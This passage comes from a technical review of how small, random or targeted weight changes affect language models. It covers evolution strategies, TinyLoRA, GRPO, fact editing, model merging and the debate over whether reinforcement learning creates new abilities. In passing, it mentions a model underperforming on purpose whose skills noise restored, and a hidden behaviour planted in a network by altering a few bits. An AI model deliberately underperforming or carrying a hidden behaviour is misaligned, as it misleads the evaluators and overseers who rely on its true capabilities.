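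ES has not consistently beaten reinforcement learning. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES software with a different version of GRPO, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. On Countdown, their 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found ES ahead on all four of their tasks when they ran it for 300 rounds. The ranking seems to depend on the settings and software, but all three groups found that ES substantially improved language models.

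### Progress without a better copy

ES might work because many small changes to a large model's weights improve it, as Gan and Isola argue. ES would then find some of these improvements among its 30 copies and move towards them. Dailey and colleagues tested this explanation by counting how many copies beat the parent in each round.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tuned in two separate runs of 500 rounds each, one on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and one on Countdown. Both runs used 30 copies, a noise scale of 0.001 and a step size of 0.0005. The parent and all the copies answered the same 800 problems, and the software always picked the most likely word, so differences in score came only from the weights.

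At first, a significant share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through training, that share fell to or near zero, yet the parent kept improving. Dailey and colleagues call this the ES paradox. They also observed it in OLMo 2 7B and in a small network with 60,000 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits.

The paradox was clearest when every round used the same large set of problems, because a larger test measures each copy more precisely. The main results are therefore scores on the training problems. Dailey and colleagues say the effect can also occur on held-out problems.

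To find out why the copies got worse, the researchers took saved versions of the model from different stages of training and made 300 random changes to each at nine noise scales. For the original model, stronger noise spread the scores out but barely changed their average. By round 100, stronger noise consistently lowered the scores. By round 500, Sudoku scores at a noise scale of 0.001 were several standard deviations below the parent's.

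The formula for smooth losses predicts this pattern. As training brings the parent closer to a peak, the slope shrinks and the curvature penalty outweighs its effect, so nearly every random change does harm.

### Why the average still improves

Each random list has a part of size uᵢ that points along the slope and a remainder at right angles to it. The sizes uᵢ are normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a perfectly straight slope, a copy's score depends only on uᵢ, so its z-score is also uᵢ.

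Copy i then contributes uᵢ × uᵢ to the movement along the slope. A square is never negative, so these contributions never cancel, and their average is 1. On average, the parent therefore moves a distance α in the useful direction, however many copies there are.

In the other d − 1 directions, the contributions are positive as often as negative, so they partly cancel. Their combined length is typically α√((d − 1)/N), which shrinks as the number of copies grows.

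With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, this noise is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful movement. At a step size of 0.0005, the parent moves 0.0005 along the slope and about 7.6 in directions that don't help. A single copy moves 84, nearly all of it in such directions. Because the curvature penalty grows with the square of the distance, the parent's penalty is only about 1/120 of a copy's, while the parent still moves about half as far along the slope as a copy typically does.

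In the earlier example, the loss has slope 1 and total curvature 100. If the curvature is spread over many directions, noise of scale 0.05 lowers the loss only 0.6% of the time, so all 30 copies are worse than the parent in about 83% of rounds. With a step size of 0.025, an average round of ES would still lower the loss by about 0.024, which is a gain of 0.025 from the slope minus a penalty of 0.001.

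The method also depends on comparing each copy's score with the average. Treated as vectors, random lists of 7 billion weight changes have almost exactly the same length, typically differing by about one part in 100,000. If the curvature is spread evenly, it therefore lowers every copy's score by nearly the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences that come from the slope.

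### Why harmful copies can be more informative

On a real network, the expected movement along the slope is smaller than α. Dailey and colleagues derive it as

α‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + (σ²/2)·tr(Q²) + s²/σ²)

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope. Q is a table of curvatures like H, but for a score that bends downwards, and tr(Q²) is large when a few directions curve strongly. In that case some copies pay a larger penalty than others, which partly hides the effect of the slope. The last term contains s, the size of small, irregular jumps in the score. These occur even without random sampling, because tiny weight changes flip individual answers from right to wrong or back.

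These jumps obscure the slope when the noise is very weak, and uneven curvature obscures it when the noise is very strong. The best noise scale lies in between, at (2s²/tr(Q²))<sup>1/4</sup>, and may be far too large for any copy to beat the parent. If 100 directions curve equally and the slope is weak, the average copy at the best scale is about five standard deviations worse than the parent.

Experiments support this account. When Dailey and colleagues reduced the noise scale on Sudoku to 0.0001 or 0.00025, more copies beat the parent, but the parent improved much less than at 0.001. They also tested 300 random directions at small and large noise scales. Directions that scored relatively well at one scale usually did so at others, even at scales where all the copies were worse than the parent.

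Another experiment used only the best of the 30 copies in each round, shrinking its random change to the length of a normal ES update before applying it to the parent. The model improved, but clearly less than with the full average. On a straight slope, the best of 30 random changes points about twice as far uphill as a typical one. After shrinking, it moves the parent only about 37% as far uphill as the average of all 30 does, with about the same amount of noise.

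### Why so few copies are enough

Thirty measurements are too few to estimate the slope accurately across billions of directions, and a typical update is almost at right angles to it. But ES doesn't need an accurate estimate as long as movement in the wrong directions does little harm. Dailey and colleagues found that adding copies increased the improvement per round only up to about 30 copies. Beyond that, more copies made the updates shorter but no better, presumably because the curvature penalty was already small.

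A related reason, suggested by earlier work that Gan and Isola cite, is that a few directions account for most of the possible improvement in a fine-tuned model, and the score hardly depends on the rest. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models also needed fewer copies. After 300 rounds on GSM8K, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the average training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. However, the larger model's reward was already about 0.9, which left less room for a difference.

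The existing mathematical guarantees don't explain these results. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that ES follows the slope reliably if the noise scale shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows, which makes the total length of each random change shrink towards zero. Noise with a total length of 84 is far from that limit, so the evidence that ES works at this scale comes from experiments and simplified models of the curvature.

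### Is this still random modification?

Random changes can still improve the model in a late round, even when every changed copy performs worse than the model it was copied from. The differences between the copies' scores contain enough information to calculate a better set of weights.

Picking only the best of 30 copies would provide at most 4.9 bits of information. If each score is the number of right answers out of 800, the 30 scores together could provide up to about 290 bits, although noise makes the useful amount much smaller.

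The lists of changes are random in Wagner's sense, but the final change to the parent isn't, because it depends on the scores. In Avida, the mutations that produced EQU stayed in the successful programs, whereas ES discards every altered copy and keeps only a calculated combination of the changes. This makes ES similar to ordinary training, except that it uses trial and error instead of calculus to work out how to change the weights.

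ES still counts as random change with selection, because it gives more weight to better versions. Its success therefore refutes the claim that random changes achieve nothing even with selection. It is consistent with the narrower claim that single random changes do harm, and the later rounds confirm that claim.

The gains can go beyond bringing out abilities from earlier training. Dailey and colleagues' digit-recognising network started with random weights, so it had no such skill to bring out. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes using ES with very large numbers of copies for the main training of a language model. The gains are harder to judge in a language model that has already been trained, because its improvement on Countdown could come from knowledge it already had.

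### Drift and forgetting

Nothing corrects the useless part of each update if the score doesn't depend on it, so it accumulates over many rounds. Hoy and colleagues describe this as a random walk, like that of a person who takes every step in a random direction and gradually ends up far from the start. After T rounds, the expected squared distance is about

α²Td/N

The researchers tuned a Qwen3 model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, for 100 rounds each, with 30 copies and a step size of 0.00075. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth.

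Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't affect Countdown may still affect other tasks. After training on all four tasks, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. But its score on a test of following exact instructions had risen from 79.7% to 81.9% with ES and fallen to 78.4% with GRPO. Across three repetitions, accuracy on Countdown averaged 74.5% just after ES training on that task and 64.9% after training on the other three, with large differences between runs. Performance on earlier tasks fell further when ES ran for 300 rounds per task.

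The size of the drift makes some forgetting plausible. In this network, a distance of 173 is equivalent to adding random noise of scale 0.0027 to every weight. When Chen and colleagues added noise to a different Qwen model, general knowledge was stable up to a scale of 0.0015, but programming had declined at 0.003. After the first task, the drift was equivalent to noise of only 0.0014, and the MMLU score had fallen by half a point.

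Abdi and colleagues saw a larger loss during training on a single task. While ES tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, fell by about 10% from its best level. Countdown accuracy had nearly stopped rising after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

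Ba and colleagues dispute that drift itself causes forgetting. In their experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the average accuracy of three models trained on GSM8K changed by only −0.5 to +1.5 percentage points on five other tasks. They suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model overfitted, or adapted too closely to its 200 training examples. This is possible, but Ba and colleagues' largest model is weak evidence against forgetting, because ES did not improve its GSM8K score, which was 91.8% before training and 91.0% after.

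Much of the drift may be unnecessary. Ba and colleagues reset the weights that had changed by 0.0015 or less to their original values, which undid 78% to 93% of the changes, and accuracy on the trained tasks remained broadly stable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES to train models to judge whether they could answer trivia questions. A small set of large weight changes also accounted for most of that improvement.

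## Small edits chosen for a purpose

Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO reached about the same accuracy as evolution strategies while moving the weights only a small fraction as far. Several groups have looked for the smallest deliberate change that still works.

### Steering a network with 13 numbers

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables called weight matrices. Developers often leave these matrices unchanged and train a small addition to each one, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a matrix of 16 million weights, with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the simplest LoRA addition is a column of 4,000 numbers multiplied by a row of 4,000, so training sets only 8,000 numbers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a result in which training 37.7 million numbers tuned GPT-3 about as well as training all 175 billion of its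 weights.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the addition much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v<sub>u</sub>P<sub>u</sub>)Vᵀ

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple operations ranked by strength. Each operation measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies the result by the operation's strength, and adds that much of one output direction. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest operations of W, with their input directions in V, strengths in Σ and output directions in U. The 2×2 matrix in brackets mixes the two operations. Each P is a fixed random matrix, and training sets only the multipliers v₁ to v<sub>u</sub>.

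Several matrices can share multipliers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in total. If up to 16 matrices share each multiplier, the whole model needs 13 multipliers.

Training chooses 13 multipliers, but this changes far more than 13 weights, because each multiplier affects nearly every weight in the matrices that use it. The directions of change are partly random. With a single multiplier, training decides only how far to move each matrix along one random combination of its strongest operations, and whether to move forwards or backwards.

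Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 word problems with GRPO, which rewards correct final answers, and separately with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce written solutions.

| Trained numbers | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training one number with GRPO raised the score by about 4 points, and training 10,000 numbers did no better than training 120. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 208 bits (26 bytes), which is about half of RandOpt's 400-bit limit and far too little to store even one bit for each training problem.

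The 15-point gain depends heavily on how the researchers measured the starting score. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, which they took from an earlier study with its own prompts and grading. Compared with that score, training 13 numbers on harder problems added only 3.6 points.

The harder problems leave more room for improvement. The next table shows the results after training with GRPO on competition mathematics.

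| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Average, including GSM8K | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

On average, changing 196 numbers produced 87% of the gain from full training, and changing 13 produced about two-thirds. The first and last columns come from the earlier study, so some of the differences may reflect how each group ran the tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a rise from 3.3% to 16.7% means four more correct answers.

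The method works much better on some models than on others. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to approach their best score. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge, and that training only has to change its style, for instance by making its solutions longer.

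With so few numbers to set, a search doesn't need calculus. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested settings of up to eight TinyLoRA numbers, fitted a curve that predicts the scores of untested settings, and used it to pick the next one to test. With up to four numbers, this method matched or beat GRPO in most comparisons across ten models, using about 30% as much computation. With two numbers, its lead over GRPO on GSM8K was 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 0.2 points for the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, probably because setting two numbers improves those models little under either method.

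### Why supervised training did worse

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the two training methods by what a model has to learn under each. A written solution contains hundreds of choices of wording and layout, most of which don't affect whether the answer is right. Supervised training gives every word equal weight, so a tiny addition uses up its capacity on imitation. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit of information, but over many attempts, the features that lead to correct answers repeatedly coincide with reward, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

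This explanation is incomplete, because a much richer signal can also work at this size. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B using reinforcement learning and an ordinary LoRA addition. They then used it as a teacher for a copy of the original model with a TinyLoRA addition. The copy wrote its own answers, and the teacher gave detailed guidance on every word. After the same number of steps, training rewards were about 10% higher than with reinforcement learning and TinyLoRA alone. Supervised training may therefore struggle because the solutions are in someone else's words, rather than because they contain too much information. Morris and colleagues had warned that results might differ if a model trained on its own outputs.

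The copies kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, even after the researchers rounded each trained number to one of five values. TinyLoRA's success therefore extends beyond mathematics.

A small addition also limits how much of a gain can be luck. An edit of C bits is one of at most 2<sup>C</sup> possible edits, and having fewer possible edits makes it less likely that one happens to fit m training questions without helping on new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang derive a limit whose main term is √(C ln 2 / 2m). For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this is about 10 percentage points, so a training score of 91% would imply a true score of at least about 81% on similar problems. The formula gives no guarantee for an edit of billions of weights. In all four of the domains that Zhu, Alur and Kang studied, the edited model's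 guaranteed score was higher than the original model's actual score.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Ordinary reinforcement learning can change every weight, but it seemed at first to leave most of them unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after this training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning typically left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

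They then reset two models to their starting weights and trained them again, updating only the weights that had changed the first time and freezing the rest, which made up most of the network. One of these models scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after unrestricted training, and every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the unrestricted version.

However, Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. For a weight of 0.0005, that is a 2% change, which bfloat16 can easily record. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a margin that depended on each weight's size and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, still far more than supervised fine-tuning did.

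Much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights looked the same after a single training step, even though the calculated update was nonzero for about 99% of them. A bfloat16 weight changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of its value. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical update is only 0.000003. The training software also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, where small updates add up until the rounded value changes. In the 32-bit copy examined in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of the weights stayed exactly the same after a training step.

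Reinforcement learning therefore moves nearly all the weights, but most of them by very little. The larger changes tend to occur in the same places across training runs, which rounding doesn't explain. Two of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs differed only in their random numbers and shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns in models trained on different data, which suggests that the original network largely determines where the changes occur.

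A much simpler change can have the same effect on test scores. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), LoRA additions matched the mathematics scores of four models trained with reinforcement learning. The additions had 0.27% to 0.49% as many numbers as the original model and were trained to imitate the four models on 100 problems.

### Editing a stored fact

Researchers can also calculate a change that replaces one fact in a model. The best-known early method is ROME, published by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and disturbed the numbers representing the subject until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one at a time. The right answer returned most reliably when they restored activations in certain middle layers at the last word of the subject.

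ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. The subject produces a list of numbers k, called a key, and the matrix turns it into another list, Wk, which carries information about the subject. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the software first searches for a list v* that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix so that the tower's key k* produces v*:

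W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and the formula uses it to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. In the simplest case, where C has no effect and all keys have the same length, the edit changes the output for another subject in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its key and the Eiffel Tower's key. A subject whose key has a cosine of 0.1 with the Eiffel Tower's receives a tenth of the change, and one whose key is at right angles to it receives none.

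MEMIT, a successor from the same group, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once; its developers tested it with up to 10,000. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, removes the part of each change that would affect a large sample of existing keys. They reported that this step improved earlier methods by more than a third on average.

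A fact edit can add information that did not exist when the model was trained. If a country elects a president after training ends, no prompt that leaves out the name can reliably get the model to produce it, but an edit can. This is strong evidence that targeted changes can add something, although one fact is much less than a skill.

Models often fail to use the new fact in reasoning. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested this with questions that combine several facts. After an edit that changes who leads a country, for example, the model might have to name the new leader's spouse. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, recalled most of the facts that ROME and MEMIT had inserted but answered fewer than a fifth of the combined questions correctly, compared with more than 40% of the corresponding questions before the edits. One plausible reason is that the edit takes effect when the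 subject appears in the text. If the model has to work out the subject itself, it may do so only after the edited layer, or with a different key.

Even simple recall can be worse than it appears. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average under realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word and checked only whether it predicted the next word, so a model that would have started with the wrong word could still get credit for the rest.

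Repeated edits also damage the model. Suppose each edit disturbs an unrelated subject by 1% of the edit's size, in a random direction. After 1,000 edits, the combined disturbance is about √1000 times as large, or 32% of a full edit. Yang and colleagues found that the methods they tested failed badly after 1,000 consecutive edits. The formula protects other knowledge only approximately, and each edit starts from a matrix that earlier edits have disturbed.

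Security researchers have also installed a chosen hidden behaviour in a network by altering very few of its stored bits.

### Adding and averaging trained models

A developer can also change a model without any new training by borrowing changes from other models. Suppose θ is a model's list of weights, and two fine-tuned versions have weights θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>. The merged model is

θ + λ(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ) + λ(θ<sub>B</sub> − θ)

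where λ sets the strength of the borrowed changes. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues studied this method in 2022. When they merged pairs of image models, the results kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average. Merging eight kept 91.2%. They could also subtract a change. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the result from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss in general text prediction.

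Averaging works here because each difference between a fine-tuned model and its original comes from calculated training and so contains a useful direction, a reason that did not apply to RandOpt's copies. Two of these differences often interfere little because they point in nearly unrelated directions.

Models trained with reinforcement learning may be harder to merge. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that their weight changes do not share main directions the way supervised models' changes do. This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to alter the same weights each time, because two runs can move the same weight in opposite directions.

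Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used evolution to decide how to merge models. They started with a Japanese language model and two mathematics models that worked mainly in English, all descended from Mistral 7B. Their software tried different mixing proportions for each layer, tested the merged models on mathematics problems in Japanese, and used the best results to choose the next proportions. It could also arrange layers from different models in a new order. They published these results in 2024:

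| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| First mathematics model | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Second mathematics model | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merged weights | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Rearranged layers | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Both methods | 55.2% | 66.2 |

The merged model scored far higher than any of its source models on questions that the search had not used. But an answer counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese, so a mathematics model that solved a problem in English got no credit. Part of the gain therefore came from combining one model's mathematical ability with another's Japanese. No source model had shown this combination, although the knowledge it required came from their earlier training. Rearranging the layers without merging the weights produced a model that was better at mathematics but worse at general Japanese tasks than any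 of the source models.

### Repeating the middle layers

An even simpler change is to run some of a model's layers twice. The middle layers all work with similar kinds of numbers, so a second pass might refine the running total further.

In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) took the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and ran a block of its layers three times, trying every possible block. All the altered models did worse than the original on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and some scored close to chance. The researchers believe that the repeated layers receive numbers unlike those they received in training.

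They then averaged the result of each pass with the earlier results, which keeps the numbers closer to normal. In 17 comparisons across three models and six tests, this raised the score in 12, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The largest gain was about one point, from 25.0% to 26.0% on GSM8K, and every gain was smaller than its stated margin of error. The three gains on WinoGrande are less convincing because the researchers had used scores on that test to choose which layers to repeat. Most of the gains were in the two Gemma models, while Llama 3 had mixed results.

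Plain repetition may work better in other models. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), prompted by a blog post reporting similar gains, reports that Qwen3-8B improved on six subjects of a difficult knowledge test when layers 18 to 22 ran twice. This result comes from one model and one benchmark, and that block of layers was the best of many tried.

Developers also copy layers permanently to make a larger model for further training. In *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), before the further training, the enlarged model scored about the same as the original.

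### Chosen and random changes of the same size

The fairest way to find out how much the choice matters is to compare a chosen change with a random one of equal size. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) does this for the whole change that turned a base model into an assistant. For each weight matrix, the researchers drew random numbers and scaled them to the length of the real change. They then tested the models on GSM8K:

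- The original base model got 63% right. After the random change, 29% to 59% of its answers ran past the length limit, and only 7% to 8% of the finished ones were right.
- The assistant got 66% right. With a random change added, it ran past the limit on 72% of the problems and got 28% of the rest right.

The real change, which was just as large, had produced a working assistant. When it was added to the base model's matrices and tested with the base model's prompt, 59% of answers went over the limit and 42% of the finished ones were right. But that prompt doesn't suit the longer answers an assistant writes.

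Changes to activations show the same contrast. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), researchers took 72 altered questions that a model got wrong and moved its activations halfway towards those for the unaltered version of each question. This corrected 51.4% of the answers, compared with 2.8% for random changes of equal length. The test favours the chosen change, because each change was calculated from the unaltered version of the same question. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) uses directions taken from a different model, and random directions of equal length did not reproduce their gains. Lys and colleagues also replaced the effect of their repeated layers with random noise of the same size. The noise lowered the score in 11 of the 17 comparisons and never raised it by more than 0.04 points.

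A well-chosen direction can also do more harm than a random one if the change is too large. Hoy and colleagues moved a model step by step along the direction that GRPO found. Accuracy rose quickly within a very short distance, then fell quickly once the model passed the point where training had stopped. This direction also damaged the model's general abilities more than random directions did over the same distance.

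## Whether the ability was added or already there

Training as few as 13 numbers can raise a language model's mathematics score, and random noise can restore the skills of a model that was underperforming on purpose. A sceptic can argue that such small or random changes never add an ability and only bring out those the model learned in its original training.

Researchers have used three main tests of whether the ability was already there. Some run the unchanged model many times to see whether it ever succeeds. Others ask for something its training could not have taught, such as an arbitrary code. A third test is whether applying the same shift for every question is enough to produce the gain. If it is, the original network must be what distinguishes one question from another.

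### Sampling the unchanged model

The best-known dispute over this objection concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer and reward the correct ones. This training clearly raises scores, but in 2025 researchers began to argue about whether the trained models could solve anything that the base models (the models before this training) could not.

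They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on the first attempt but has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

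This can happen when training makes a model more consistent but less varied. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while the trained version solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10%. With 50 attempts, the base model almost always solves both, and the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues saw a similar trade-off during training. The average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

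A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and five of six from AIME. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming tests, where guessing is much harder, showed the same pattern.

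Some changes do pass this test. A base model scored higher at every number of attempts after training on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This strengthens the case against reinforcement learning, because failing the test would prove nothing if no change could pass it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's one-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its 64-attempt score from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those 64-attempt scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. This is weak evidence for the paper's general conclusion that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's abilities but does not expand them.

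### Tasks with many steps

Sampling is a weaker test when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice sampling it would not have turned up a complete solution.

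*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that use tools such as search over several rounds, varying the number of attempts and the number of rounds. The trained agents' lead over the base models grew with more attempts instead of shrinking, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning can teach new capabilities. But it also finds that training mainly shifted the agents towards strategies the base models already had, especially in how they used the information they found. The other side could call this sharpening existing abilities. The disagreement is partly about whether reliably combining old steps counts as a new ability.

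Reinforcement learning may also fail to find such combinations by itself. A model that succeeds once in 10 billion attempts almost never earns a reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small arithmetic problems in which each problem needs the previous answer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems greatly improved a model that had seen worked examples of two-problem chains, but did not improve a model that had learned only the separate problems. The paper cites an earlier experiment with a conflicting result, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

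Training on two-part problems may help in the same way that rewarding simpler functions led to EQU in Avida. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second could not be solved without the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% on three-part problems after training on these pairs, and 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with many more attempts.

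Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked at the structure of solutions instead. They found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than the training problems contained, and could build types of expression that did not appear in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

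Inventing a new method seems much harder than combining old ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models much better at individual mathematical skills, but their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

The dispute was still open in 2026. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning improves a model on tasks it can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. This fits most of the results, but to test it, researchers would need to locate that limit before training, because afterwards they could place it wherever the model had improved.

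### Rewards that have nothing to do with correctness

Some models improve even when trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that models in the same family also improved when the rewards depended only on format or even favoured wrong answers.

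A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model cannot have learned mathematics from it. The ability behind the 21.4-point gain was already in the model. New skill accounts for at most the additional 7.7 points gained with correct rewards, and those may also have come from existing ability.

It is less clear how random rewards can improve a model. One explanation involves clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while a word at 85% has a ceiling of 102%, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel exactly, and the net effect may favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

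Another explanation for the gains is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest of the text for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights could do so for 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that this kind of training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, the latent ability that the rewards brought out was recall of those answers rather than skill at mathematics.

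Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and that strong models of other families can also benefit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random symbols instead of mathematics problems and rewarded its responses at random. An instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded each string. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on random symbols without the instruction had a sharply different effect. The instruction also told the model how to lay out its final answer, so some of the gain may come from better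 formatting, as it did for RandOpt. The training contained no mathematics, so it is hard to see how any of the gain could be a new mathematical ability.

These experiments support the sceptic's objection for particular models and tests. They don't show that correct rewards can only do what random ones do.

### One push for every input

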